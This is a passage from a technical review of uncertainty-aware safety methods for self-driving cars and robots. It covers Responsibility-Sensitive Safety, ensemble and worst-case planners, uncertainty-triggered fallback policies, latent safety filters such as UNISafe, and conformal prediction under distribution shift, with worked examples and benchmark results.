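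NHTSA is investigating this earlier period. The agency opened a preliminary evaluation on 28 January, covering an estimated 3,067 vehicles with Waymo's fifth-generation system, to find out whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the hour and the children nearby. The agency planned to examine how the system is meant to behave around school zones, whether it obeys posted speed limits, and what it does after an impact. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* reports that, according to federal records, the collision was the second time a Waymo had made contact with a child.

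The NTSB published its preliminary findings on 3 March 2026 and has not yet determined the probable cause. In June, Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* (2026) still described the collision as under investigation. Knowing whether Waymo's software allowed for a child in the gap between the cars, and what speed it assumed for her, would help to answer NHTSA's question.

### Checking the output of a learned planner

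RSS can work with a learned planner because it restricts what the car does, regardless of how the planner chose the action. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a planner trained by reinforcement learning that proposes how hard to accelerate, brake or move sideways over the next second. A separate program can check each proposal against the RSS limits before it reaches the controls. In a later paper, they call this a "safety seal".

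Suppose a learned planner follows another car at 20 m/s, with a gap of 25 metres, and proposes accelerating at 1 m/s². With the values from the first example, the minimum gap is 29 metres, so the situation is dangerous. The checker may allow the acceleration during the half-second response time, but must then replace it with braking of at least 5 m/s² until the gap is safe again. It makes the same comparison for every other road user and applies the strictest limit. Because the definitions are designed to keep these limits from conflicting, the checker never has to analyse the whole scene at once.

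*Occlusion-aware Risk Assessment and Driving Strategy for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) converts the risk from a hidden area into a speed limit that falls as the risk rises. The limit can be added to any planner as a constraint, or used to reject proposed paths that exceed it.

Engineers can also test the rules in simulation. *Slow Down, Move Over* describes software that tests whether a simulated car's behaviour matches the proven model and reports any counterexample back to the model. But a checker does not improve a bad planner, so if the planner keeps approaching the limit, the car will keep braking hard. The Mobileye researchers meant the limits for extreme cases and wanted the planner to drive so that the limits would rarely be needed.

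### If perception is wrong

The common objection to RSS is that its guarantee holds only if perception is accurate. The checker cannot calculate a gap to a motorcycle that the sensors have missed, and it will brake as hard for a false object as for a real one. Errors in measured speed also change the minimum gap. If the front car in the first example is actually travelling at 15 m/s instead of 20, the minimum gap is 40 metres, not 29.

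Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reply that developers can test perception separately. Recordings cannot fully test a planner, because its actions change how other drivers behave, but they can test a detector if people have marked the real objects in them. They also propose that any object should be detectable by at least two independent sensing systems. If each system failed once in about 32,000 hours and the failures were independent, both would fail in the same hour only about once in a billion hours. They estimate that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would then be enough for validation.

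The reply depends heavily on the two systems failing independently. If the second system also fails in 1% of the hours in which the first one does, both fail about once in 3.2 million hours, more than 300 times as often as the target allows. Heavy rain can impair a camera and a lidar at once, and two neural networks trained on similar roads may both fail to recognise the same unusual object. Testers would have to measure how often the systems fail together, which again requires far more data than measuring each one alone.

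Zheng and colleagues similarly argue that the protection from safety supervisors that act once the system has identified the situation depends on how reliable and well calibrated that identification is. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model, cites several extensions of RSS, including PURSS, which tries to account for uncertain perception. Other safety filters intervene when a learned model's own uncertainty is high, but they too need an uncertainty estimate that rises when perception is wrong.

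## Planning by the most pessimistic of several learned models

An ensemble, which is a set of networks trained for the same task, can provide an uncertainty estimate based on how much the networks' outputs differ. Shared training data keep the outputs close in familiar scenes, but each network extrapolates differently in unfamiliar ones, so the estimate rises. A planner can respond by slowing down, or by choosing a path that gets a tolerable score even from the network that rates it lowest.

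### Slowing down where the networks disagree

In *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017) used disagreement among networks to let small robots learn from their own collisions. A robot has to hit some obstacles to learn to recognize a coming collision, but slow collisions do little damage. Their robots therefore moved slowly wherever the networks disagreed and sped up as they gathered data.

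Each network takes a small greyscale camera image and a planned series of movements, and outputs a number f. The logistic function L(f) = 1/(1 + e^(−f)) turns this number into a probability of collision. Before that conversion, the planner adds a multiple λ of the standard deviation across the networks:

P = L(mean of f + λ × standard deviation of f).

The total penalty for a movement is a penalty for departing from the task, such as by flying below the target speed, plus a fixed weight times P times the square of the speed.

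Suppose the mean of f is −3, which on its own means a 4.7% chance of collision. With λ = 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, P rises to 12%. With a standard deviation of 2, it rises to 73%, and the robot would have to move at about 40% of its speed in the 12% case to keep the collision cost the same. Because the logistic curve is almost flat near 0 and 1, a planner that converted the outputs to probabilities before comparing them could miss a large disagreement.

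Kahn and colleagues tested whether any extra caution would have made the robots safer, even if it didn't reflect real uncertainty. In a simulation of a four-rotor drone flying past a pillar, they replaced the uncertainty term with a constant. Constants of 0.1, 1 and 10 made the drone fly worse without making it safer. A constant of 100 made it much safer, but its performance fell sharply. The real uncertainty term lowered the speed of collisions with a smaller loss of performance, so it carried information about the surroundings.

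A real quadrotor also crashed much less often with the uncertainty term, especially at high speed, but it took longer to approach its target speed. A toy car had 13% fewer crashes above 0.6 metres per second and made similar progress. The car result comes from only two repetitions of each setting, and about 30% of the final drives still ended in a collision with either method.

### Scoring a path by its worst model

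In *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020) used an ensemble of models to choose whole paths for a car. Their method, robust imitative planning, learns from recordings of expert driving. Given the sensor readings, each model estimates how likely an expert would be to drive a particular path. It predicts each position along the path with a normal distribution that depends on the scene and the earlier positions. The path's score is the sum of the logarithms of these probability densities, so paths that look more like expert driving score higher.

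The planner then chooses the path

y* = arg max over y of [ min over k of log q_k(y | x) + log p(G | y) ].

Here y is a candidate path, x the sensor readings, q_k the density given by model k, and G the next goal point on the route. The minimum is the lowest score any model gives the path, and the last term is higher for paths that end near the goal. The planner adjusts a candidate path step by step to raise the total, and repeats the search as the car moves.

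Suppose a car has trained only at ordinary junctions and now approaches a roundabout. Two candidate paths end at the same exit, so the goal term does not affect the choice. The scores below are invented.

| | Straight across the central island | Around the island |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | −1 | −4 |
| Model 2 | −1 | −4 |
| Model 3 | −9 | −5 |
| Average score | −3.7 | −4.3 |
| Worst score | −9 | −5 |

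Two of the models treat the roundabout as an ordinary junction, so the path across the island has the best average score. Choosing by the worst score instead selects the path around it. This is close to the doubt rule at sea, since a low score from one model is enough to count against a path.

Averaging the scores is also somewhat pessimistic, because the scores are logarithms. If model 3 had scored the path across the island below −11, a planner using the average would also have gone around. A planner that averaged the probability densities themselves would choose the path across the island however low model 3 scored it. Filos and colleagues tested both the average of the logarithms and the worst score.

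"Worst" here means least like an expert's driving, not most harmful, so all the imitation models could give a low score to a safe but rare manoeuvre, such as pulling onto the verge to avoid debris. The worst cases in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, by contrast, are physical, such as a car in front braking as hard as it can.

### The CARNOVEL test

Filos and colleagues designed a benchmark called CARNOVEL because existing tests in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, let agents train on the scenarios they would be tested on. Two earlier systems had success rates of almost 100% on the standard CARLA challenge, but only 8% and 20% on CARNOVEL's roundabouts.

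All agents learned from recordings of an expert, CARLA's rule-based autopilot, driving in one simulated town. The team then tested them in a busy town and on roundabouts, hills and turns that were not right-angled, none of which appeared in training. Each route was run ten times from varied starting conditions. A trip succeeded only if the car reached its destination without an accident or a traffic violation. The single model in the table is an earlier planner of the same kind without an ensemble.

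| Task | Trips | Single model | Ensemble, best score | Ensemble, average score | Ensemble, worst score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual turns | 70 | 74.3% | 68.6% | 84.3% | 87.1% |
| Hills | 40 | 70.0% | 75.0% | 97.5% | 87.5% |
| Roundabouts | 50 | 20.0% | 6.0% | 38.0% | 42.0% |
| Busy town | 110 | 47.1% | 50.9% | 64.5% | 62.7% |

Planning by the models' average score succeeded on 188 of the 270 trips, and planning by their worst score on 186, compared with about 142 for the single model. Planning by their best score, an optimistic rule, succeeded on only 137. An ensemble therefore helps only if low scores count against a plan, but these results give no reason to prefer the strict worst case to the average.

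The worst-case planner had 21% to 46% fewer infractions per kilometre than the averaging planner on three of the four tasks, but about seven times as many on hills. The standard errors are large (14 percentage points for both planners' success rates on unusual turns), so either planner could do better if the test were repeated.

One agent received exact information about the scene from the simulator, so its failures could not come from poor perception. It succeeded on 65.5% of trips in the busy town, slightly more than either ensemble planner, but on 5% or less in each of the other tasks, where the roads were of a shape it had never driven.

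The team also tested the planners on nuScenes, a set of recordings from real cars in Boston and Singapore. In Boston, the worst-case planner's path ended on average 7.45 metres from where the human driver had gone, compared with 7.62 metres for the planner that averaged the models and 8.22 metres for the single model. The planners did not control a car, and the team could not choose the recordings, so the result does not show how the planners cope with unfamiliar roads.

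### Asking an expert for help

The planner's formula always returns a path, even if every model gives it a terrible score. A variant of the method, adaptive robust imitative planning, therefore checks how far the models disagree about the chosen path. It calculates the variance

u(y) = Var over k of log q_k(y | x),

and asks an expert to take over if u exceeds a threshold. In the roundabout example, the variance is about 14 for the path across the island and 0.2 for the path around it. The program adds the expert's driving to its data and updates the models during the drive, so they should disagree less the next time.

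Filos and colleagues tested whether disagreement between models gives warning of a crash by collecting 50 crashes for each method and checking that method's uncertainty four seconds before each crash. The ensemble's variance was a useful warning sign, but the single model's likelihood score was not. A path can get a low score just because experts rarely drive it, so one model's score does not distinguish a rare manoeuvre from an unfamiliar scene.

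The designers set the threshold on separate data so that it misses no more than a chosen share of dangerous cases, however many needless requests result. On the tasks where the basic planners had done worst, the success rate rose as the expert gave more demonstrations.

In these tests the expert was again CARLA's autopilot, which can respond immediately. A person who has been looking elsewhere would use part of a four-second warning before taking control. Filos and colleagues also acknowledge that their updates need many demonstrations and can make the models forget what they learned earlier. They mention switching to a safe driving policy as an alternative to asking a human.

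### Models that are wrong together

An ensemble detects an unfamiliar scene only if its models disagree about it. All the models in robust imitative planning have the same architecture and are trained on recordings from the same town. If those recordings contain no standing water, every model may give a high score to driving straight into it. The lowest score is then still high and the variance is low, so the planner neither changes its path nor requests help.

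Kahn and colleagues train each network in an ensemble on its own random resample of the data, a technique called bootstrapping. They argue that the networks will agree where data are dense, because the resamples are similar there, and differ more where data are sparse. This argument has theoretical support for large numbers of networks, but a robot has little time to run them. The simulated drone used 50 networks and the real robots only 5, and the team warns that so few often give inaccurate estimates of uncertainty.

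Kahn and colleagues also used dropout, which switches off random parts of each network and compares the outputs. This takes much less computation than training more networks, but it tends to understate the uncertainty. They acknowledge that overly optimistic estimates can lead to catastrophic failures and overly pessimistic ones leave the robot "perpetually scared".

Resampling cannot add a kind of scene that is missing from the data. Models trained on recordings from different towns, or with different sensors, would probably share fewer blind spots, but neither study tested this. Disagreement within the ensemble still gave warning of crashes that a single model's score did not, so using an ensemble reduces missed hazards even if it doesn't eliminate them.

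Filos and colleagues show examples of failures in CARNOVEL in which the models disagreed strongly, as they should in an unfamiliar scene, but the planner still could not find a good path. A system can recognise an unfamiliar scene without being able to drive in it, and ranking paths by their worst score helps only if at least one of them is good.

### Scoring a path by its worst point

More recent planners have looked for the worst case elsewhere. Ryu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SUPER-AD*, describe a planner that works from cameras alone and scores a path by its most doubtful point. A single network draws a map of the surroundings from above and estimates, for every pixel, the probability p that a car can drive there. A measure of ambiguity, H, is 0 if p is 0 or 1 and rises to 1 if p is one half. The safety score of the pixel is

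S = p(1 − H) + 0.5H.

The planner discards any path that crosses a pixel marked as undrivable, and weights each remaining path by the lowest S along it.

Suppose one path crosses nine pixels with p = 0.99 and one with p = 0.6, while a second path crosses ten pixels with p = 0.9. The first path has the higher average probability (0.95 against 0.90), but its lowest safety score is 0.50, compared with 0.71 for the second. The planner therefore favours the second path, which is fairly good throughout.

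Ambiguity pulls the score towards one half, so the formula is conservative only where the ground is probably clear. Where the ground is probably not clear, ambiguity raises the score, and a pixel with p = 0.1 gets a score of 0.29.

Ryu and colleagues tested the planner on NAVSIM, a benchmark made from recordings of real traffic. On its hardest and most safety-critical scenes, the planner scored 69.7 out of 100. Two competitors that also used lidar scored 67.3 and 66.2, and the human drivers scored 89.7. Most of the planner's improvement over the team's basic camera system came from the map rather than the treatment of uncertainty. The basic system scored 59.7. Adding the map raised the score to 66.6, adding uncertainty raised it to 69.2, and adding a term that encourages the car to follow its lane raised it to 69.7.

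The uncertainty in this system is aleatoric, caused by rain, distance or a blocked view. The system has only one network, so it cannot measure disagreement between models. It therefore does not address the problem Filos and colleagues studied, a clear view of something the network has never encountered. Ryu and colleagues leave the model's own uncertainty to future work. NAVSIM also replays recorded traffic, which does not react to the car.

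### Passing uncertainty on to the planner

Shah and colleagues, who ran the experiment with exaggerated uncertainty described earlier, also tested how much a planner benefits when its prediction model accounts for uncertainty about each object's class. They compared two predictors with almost the same design. HAICU can take in class probabilities, such as 70% pedestrian and 30% cyclist, but Trajectron++ cannot. A third method assumed that everyone would keep their current speed and direction. Each supplied predictions to the same planner in simulated traffic that reacted to the car.

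| | Overall score, planning 3 seconds ahead | Overall score, planning 8 seconds ahead |
|---|---|---|
| HAICU | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Trajectron++ | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Constant speed and direction | 0.70 | 0.72 |

At eight seconds, the learned predictor without class uncertainty did worse than the assumption that nobody would turn or brake. HAICU did best, although its best guesses about positions were off by 5.7 metres on average, compared with 4.7 for Trajectron++. HAICU gave higher probability to what the other road users actually did, and this planner uses the whole range of predicted positions to decide where not to drive.

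But the test does not isolate the benefit of passing on class uncertainty. The nuPlan benchmark contains no class probabilities, so HAICU ran without the information it was designed to use. Its advantage must come from training on different recordings that did include class probabilities, from other effects of its design, or partly from chance. Both predictors also scored the same on a general measure of calibration at eight seconds.

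### Responding only to doubt that changes the plan

A planner that responds to all uncertainty will sometimes respond to objects that do not affect its route. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Matters*, argue that a system should respond only if resolving the doubt would improve its plan. In their system, called SIGMA, the car's own computer handles ordinary driving and can send difficult scenes to a larger model on a remote server. To decide whether to do so, the system calculates

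expected planning gain = average of (J₀ − J) / J₀,

where J₀ is the cost of the best plan under the car's present cautious picture of the scene, and J is the cost of the best plan under one possible resolution of the doubt. The average covers many simulated resolutions.

Suppose a plan that goes around an unidentified object has a cost of 100, and there is an even chance that better information would allow a plan with a cost of 80. The expected gain from that information is 10%. If the object is on the far pavement, the plan's cost is the same whatever the object is, so the gain is zero even if the detector is very uncertain. The system contacts the server only if the expected gain outweighs the costs of the request and the delay, and if the answer is expected to arrive before the car reaches the object.

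Chen and colleagues tested SIGMA on a 110-metre simulated route with seven vehicles and four objects of unfamiliar kinds, including traffic cones and a rubbish bin. A car that relied on its own computer treated the unfamiliar objects as obstacles and took 25.9 seconds. A car that contacted the server every five seconds took 24.1 seconds and made four requests. A car using SIGMA took 22.4 seconds and made two requests. These times come from one route, but the team also reports success rates more than 6% higher than with fixed-interval requests in tests with moving obstacles.

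The principle agrees with decision theory, in which information is worthless if it cannot change the choice, but the formula is narrower. If better information reveals a danger the car had overlooked, the new plan will usually score worse than the old one, and the formula counts this as a loss. The formula therefore works only if the car's current picture of its surroundings is already more cautious than the improved one. SIGMA enlarges the outline of each detected object to allow for errors in its position. But the onboard detector flagged only 61% of the unfamiliar objects in the team's perception test, and the system cannot account for uncertainty about objects the detector misses.

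### When no path is acceptable

Pessimism can also rule out every path. *Predictive Control for Driving under Uncertain Road Geometry Estimated from Onboard Vision* (Trisovic, Carron and Zeilinger, 2025) presents a controller that samples several road shapes consistent with the camera image and searches for one steering plan that stays on the road in all of them. In simulation it kept to the road better than a controller that used only the best estimate. But on a road 4 metres wide, the centre of a car 2 metres wide can be at most 1 metre from the middle of the road, so no plan fits two sampled road shapes whose middles are more than 2 metres apart at the same point.

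Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the Robot*, described this failure for robots moving through crowds and called it the freezing robot problem. Once the surroundings become too complex, the planner finds every way forward unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless manoeuvres. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, points out that a workable path usually exists.

One reason a planner may reject a passable gap is that its uncertainty about where people will be grows the further ahead it looks. Suppose a robot half a metre wide wants to pass between two people who are 1.5 metres apart, which leaves 1 metre to spare. If the planner allows for each person to drift towards the gap at half a metre per second, the spare metre is gone after one second, and a planner that looks three seconds ahead will reject the gap. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian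 Crowds* (2018) calls this effect an "uncertainty explosion".

Trautman and Krause argued that uncertainty has little to do with freezing, so better predictions alone would not solve the problem. In a dense crowd, the people ahead may really be too close together for the robot to pass. People get through because others make room for them, and a planner that predicts each person's path separately leaves this out. Trautman, Krause and two co-authors then built a planner that expects people to cooperate in avoiding collisions, and tested it in real crowds. *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* reports 488 runs.

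Expecting cooperation is optimistic. A robot at walking pace can stop if a pedestrian does not step aside, but a car at 30 mph may not be able to. *Frozone* (2020) avoids relying on cooperation by predicting where pedestrians are likely to block the robot and steering away from those areas early. The method is meant for crowds of up to about one person per square metre.

*Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024) extends the term to a milder form of the problem, in which a vehicle keeps moving but too cautiously, as when a self-driving car creeps across an intersection. It cites an experiment in which a robot's performance became three times worse as crowd density rose from 0.2 to 0.55 people per square metre. Another robot did not stop completely until the density reached 0.55. A test that counts only complete stops would miss most of this loss.

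Adding a model to an ensemble can lower a path's worst score but never raise it, so a planner that accepts only paths above a fixed score will have fewer to choose from as the ensemble grows. Robust imitative planning avoids this because it compares paths and always takes the best available. It can still choose a bad path when all of them are bad, which is why the variant that asks an expert for help needs a threshold. If no expert responds, that threshold can leave the car without an acceptable path.

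Filos and colleagues suggest, but did not test, a softer rule for cases in which a single badly fitted model dominates the result. It replaces the minimum score with the average of the lowest scores, known as the conditional value at risk. In the roundabout example, averaging the two lowest scores gives −5 for the path across the island and −4.5 for the path around it, so the planner would still go around. With a larger ensemble, one faulty model would have less influence, but so would one model that was right when the others were wrong.

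Published tests provide little evidence of how often planners freeze in unfamiliar conditions. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026) notes that many demonstrations in dense crowds neither report a controlled density nor test densities beyond those used in development. A planner that moves freely in such a demonstration might still freeze in a denser crowd.

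## Safety filters that override a learned controller when it is uncertain

A safety filter can substitute a backup action instead of accepting the best of several bad paths. The checker in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety does this based on fixed assumptions about other road users. Other filters override the learned model when it is uncertain, which helps only if the backup action is safer than the one it replaces.

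### Switching to a backup policy

Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2020), in *Tactical Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation*, trained an agent to drive a simulated 16-metre truck on a three-lane, one-way highway. Ten networks each estimate an action's value, the total future reward it should bring. The action's uncertainty is the standard deviation of the ten estimates divided by their mean. The program excludes every action whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold and picks the best remaining action. If no action is left, the truck stays in its lane and brakes at 4 m/s².

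Each network adds to its estimate the output of a partner network with fixed random weights, which makes the networks less likely to agree by accident in an unfamiliar scene. Training cancels out the partner's effect where there are data, but elsewhere the effect remains and makes the estimates differ.

In ordinary traffic the uncertainty about the chosen action settled at around 0.01, so the team set the threshold at 0.02. They then put a stopped vehicle 300 metres ahead of the truck, with slower traffic blocking the next lane. All vehicles in training had been moving, and the agent gave the highest value to continuing at 25 m/s. But the uncertainty exceeded the threshold as soon as the stopped vehicle came within the 200-metre sensor range, and the truck braked. The truck needed about 78 metres to stop. An agent with a single network braked too late and crashed.

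In another test, a car approached from behind in the next lane at 55 m/s. The controller's uncertainty was too high for changing lanes but not for staying in lane and braking gently, so the truck let the car pass before changing lanes. These are single demonstrations and don't measure failure rates. The team also left the uncertainty threshold off in the ordinary test drives, so the results don't show how often it would cause needless braking.

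Hoel, Tram and Sjöberg (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation for Tactical Decision-Making in Intersections*, applied the method to a car crossing an intersection. The fallback took over when doubt exceeded 0.2, and 99% of the chosen actions had a doubt below 0.15. The trained agent collided occasionally in 100 test drives that resembled its training, and the fallback prevented all of these collisions. It also prevented most collisions when the other cars drove at up to 20 m/s instead of 8 to 12 m/s, though it came on more often as their speed rose. The fallback could brake at up to 10 m/s², twice the limit for normal actions. No vehicle followed the car in this simulation, so hard braking could not cause a rear-end crash.

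*Ensemble Quantile Networks* (2021), a follow-up by Hoel's group, adds a separate threshold for aleatoric uncertainty, such as not knowing whether an approaching car will turn. Each network estimates the whole range of possible rewards, and the backup policy takes over if that range is too wide or the networks disagree too much. The table shows results for a 12-metre truck crossing dense traffic with a partly blocked view.

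| Limit on the spread of outcomes | Limit on disagreement | Collisions | Average time to cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.9% | 32.0 s |
| 2.0 | None | 0.5% | 38.4 s |
| 1.5 | None | 0.3% | 47.2 s |
| 1.0 | None | 0.0% | 71.1 s |
| 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.0% | 48.9 s |

Tightening the limit on outcomes from 1.5 to 1.0 removed the last collisions but added 24 seconds to each crossing. Adding a limit on disagreement also removed them, and added less than 2 seconds. The collision rates are higher than they would be in real traffic, because the simulated drivers never braked for the truck. When the researchers raised the other cars' top speed from 15 to 25 m/s, a strict limit on disagreement kept collisions close to zero, but more trips ran out of time.

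### Computing the point of no return

Hoel's agents check uncertainty only for the action they are about to take. If uncertainty first rises when the car is too close to stop, the backup comes too late. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) address this problem in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, presented at the Conference on Robot Learning. Their filter, UNISafe, uses states computed in advance from which a robot can still avoid failure.

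The filter relies on a world model, a neural network that learns from recordings how a scene changes after each action. An encoder compresses the camera images into a list of numbers, the latent state z. The model predicts the next latent state from the present one and a proposed action, so it can simulate a long series of actions. A classifier trained on labelled failures gives each state a safety margin ℓ(z), which is negative if the state is a failure.

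A positive margin does not mean that the robot can stay safe. Suppose the margin is a car's distance to a stationary obstacle. At 20 m/s, with braking at 8 m/s² and no room to steer around, the car needs 25 metres to stop. At 20 metres its margin is still positive, but a crash is already certain. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, an established method in control theory, accounts for this with a value

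V(z) = min { ℓ(z), max over a of V(z′) },

where z′ is the state that follows action a. V is the smallest margin the robot will ever have if it always acts as safely as possible. At 30 metres the car in the example has V = 5, and at 20 metres it has V = −5.

Seo and colleagues cannot solve this equation exactly for camera images, so they approximate V by reinforcement learning inside the world model. The training also produces a fallback policy, which picks the action with the highest V. The filter predicts the state that the controller's proposed action would lead to. If V at that state is above a small positive limit, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the fallback policy takes over.

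### Counting unfamiliar states as failures

The calculation is reliable only if the world model predicts futures accurately. Seo and colleagues give an example in which the training images never show a simulated car entering a forbidden rectangle. When the world model predicts what happens if the car drives in, the predicted car jumps to a safe position elsewhere, so V is high for an action that should be ruled out.

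UNISafe detects such errors with an ensemble of 5 or 10 small networks that each predict a normal distribution for the next latent state. Its uncertainty score u is the entropy (a measure of spread) of the combined distribution minus the average entropy of the individual distributions. If two networks predict the same wide distribution, as they should for a coin toss, u is zero. If their distributions are equally wide but have centres two standard deviations apart, u is 0.38, and it approaches 0.69 as the centres move further apart. The score therefore rises with epistemic uncertainty and is largely unaffected by randomness that all the networks predict.

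The filter then replaces the safety margin with

min { ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) },

where ε is the threshold and κ a positive constant. If u exceeds ε, the margin is negative even if the classifier sees no danger. This is the doubt rule in mathematical form, with a threshold in place of "any doubt". It is also stricter than the rule at sea, which deems only a risk to exist and leaves the response to the vessel's role, while UNISafe treats the unfamiliar state as a failure in itself. Because V looks ahead, the robot also keeps away from states that would inevitably lead it into unfamiliar ones.

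### Tests on a simulated car and a robot arm

The simulated car moves at a constant 1 m/s and can only go straight or turn left or right at a fixed rate. Seo and colleagues could calculate exactly which states were unsafe, meaning that the car could no longer avoid failure. In one experiment, the training data contained 1,000 safe drives and no failures. UNISafe misclassified 5% of the unsafe states as safe and 7% of the safe states as unsafe. Setting ε too optimistically did much more harm than setting it too cautiously. Raising it by 0.3 made UNISafe miss 56% of the unsafe states, while lowering it by 0.3 reduced the misses to 3% and raised the false alarms to 15%.

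A second experiment used a round obstacle and 50 random drives, some of which included failures. A filter that used only the labelled failures missed 30% of the unsafe states, while UNISafe missed 5%. From 181 difficult starting positions, in which the car pointed towards the obstacle, UNISafe kept the car safe in 82% of cases and the other filter in 63%. Across about 10,000 safe starting positions, however, the rates were 97% and 98%, so UNISafe helped only in the difficult cases. With 500 random drives instead of 50, the two filters classified states equally well.

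The rule could also make a car needlessly cautious after it had avoided the round obstacle. The car could then leave the area covered by the training data, where it was safe but the model was highly uncertain. To prevent this, the team tracked the car's true position and switched off the penalty for unfamiliarity outside that area. A vehicle on the road has no equivalent information about which unfamiliar places are harmless.

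In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. The table gives results from 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Succeeded | Failed | Ran out of time | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe with a cruder measure of doubt | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

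The filter with the cruder measure, which does not separate epistemic uncertainty from randomness, had slightly fewer failures than the standard version, although Seo and colleagues credit theirs with the lowest rate. The difference of two percentage points may be due to chance. Accepting 20 more timeouts to prevent 2 failures would be worthwhile only if a failure did more than ten times the harm of a timeout. When the arm ran a controller that imitated recorded demonstrations, UNISafe cut failures from 44% to 15% but raised timeouts from 4% to 28%, so most of the prevented failures became unfinished tasks.

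The team also tested the filters on a real robot arm playing Jenga, in which a player pulls a block from a tower and puts it on top. They replayed the actions from 50 recordings in which the tower had collapsed. The tower collapsed in 8% of the replays with UNISafe and 82% with the filter that accounted only for labelled failures. Since every recording came from a failed attempt, this test measures missed hazards but not false alarms.

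These tasks share some of the difficulties of driving. The robot works from images, no simple formula describes failure, and an action can make failure inevitable before anything visibly goes wrong. But a Jenga tower, unlike a driver or pedestrian, has no intentions that can change and does not react to being watched, and the simulated car had no other traffic around it. The researchers could also collect 90 real tower collapses as training data at almost no expense. Above all, a robot arm can usually stop and hold still safely, while a car in traffic may not be able to.

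### Setting the threshold by conformal prediction

Hoel and colleagues chose their thresholds by looking at the uncertainty in ordinary test drives, and suggested developing a more systematic method in future work. Seo and colleagues used conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets a threshold from data without assuming that errors follow any particular distribution.

The designer first collects n scores, such as levels of doubt, from cases that played no part in training. For an error rate α, the threshold is the k-th smallest score, where

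k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up,

as *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (2026) sets out. With 199 scores and an error rate of 5%, k = 200 × 0.95 = 190, so the designer sorts the scores and takes the 190th smallest.

The proof assumes only exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the old and new scores is equally likely. A new score is therefore equally likely to take any of the 200 possible ranks. At least 190 of those ranks put it at or below the threshold, so the probability of this is at least 95%. Very low error rates require many old scores, at least 9,999 for a rate of 1 in 10,000.

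The 95% is an average over possible calibration sets and new cases. For any particular set of 199 scores, the true rate typically differs from 95% by about 1.5 percentage points. The rate can also vary between types of scene. If a tenth of the driving took place at night, a threshold could be right 97% of the time by day and 77% at night and still average 95%.

Seo and colleagues calibrated their threshold only on familiar data, because by definition they had no examples of the unfamiliar. The resulting guarantee therefore limits false alarms, in which the filter classifies a familiar situation as unfamiliar. It does not limit missed hazards. Those depend on the score, and an unfamiliar situation will pass the test if the networks happen to agree.

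Successive moments of one recording are also too similar to count as separate cases, so the team gave each recording one score, the level of doubt that 95% of its steps stay below (90% for Jenga). Using the highest doubt in each recording would have given a stronger guarantee, but a few noisy values then raised the threshold and the filter missed more unfamiliar situations. For Jenga they had 30 recordings and allowed a 10% error rate, so the threshold was the 28th smallest score. With so few recordings, the true error rate typically differs from the target by about 5 percentage points.

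### When the data change

Conformal prediction can limit missed hazards if the score is a prediction error. Suppose a model predicts where another car will be in two seconds, and 190 of 199 test errors are no more than 3 metres. A planner that keeps 3 metres away from each predicted position will avoid the other car's true position at least 95% of the time. This holds only if new errors are exchangeable with the test errors. The guarantee is most needed under distribution shift, such as in fog or on an unfamiliar road, but errors there may be larger, and far more than 5% may exceed 3 metres.

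*A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) reports a test of calibrated error margins on nuScenes, a set of driving recordings from Boston and Singapore. A simple model predicted that every vehicle would keep its speed and direction, and the margin around each prediction was meant to contain the vehicle's true position 90% of the time. A margin calibrated on other traffic did so only 66.9% of the time for vehicles that turned. A version that corrects for the difference between turning vehicles and the calibration traffic restored coverage to 90.5%. Calibrating in Boston and testing in Singapore made hardly any difference by comparison, since the 90th-percentile errors in the two cities were 23.9 and 23.7 metres. A margin that large can meet the coverage target and still be useless, because a car that stayed 24 metres away from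 every predicted position could hardly drive in a city.

A shift can also make the system too cautious. In *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026), a model calibrated on nuScenes vehicles moving below 5 m/s covered 99.8% of the faster ones, against a target of 90%. The paper presents this as evidence of robustness, but it means the predicted regions were larger than necessary at higher speeds. The proof of conformal prediction does not establish how coverage will change under such a shift.

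One remedy is to give more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new conditions. For example, if rain is twice as common in use as in calibration, rainy cases count double. *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) explains that this restores the guarantee if the relation between inputs and outcomes has not changed and the designer knows the right weights. Weighting cannot help if the calibration data contain no rain.

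Another remedy is to set a stricter threshold by adding the size of the shift to the required percentile. This method follows from a result by Barber and colleagues, which *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) applies to control. The size of the shift is the largest difference in any event's probability between the old and new conditions. If it is at most 3%, a 5% error rate calls for the 98th percentile (the 196th smallest of 199 scores) instead of the 95th. If it could be 5% or more, no finite threshold is high enough. The designer also has to know the limit on the shift in advance, which is difficult for conditions that nobody has recorded.

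*When Environments Shift* (2026) describes a planner that measures an observable feature of the new conditions, such as traffic density, then generates matching synthetic data and recalibrates on it. The planner remained safe under several kinds of shift in ORCA, a simulator in which moving agents avoid one another, but it can respond only to changes its designers chose to measure.

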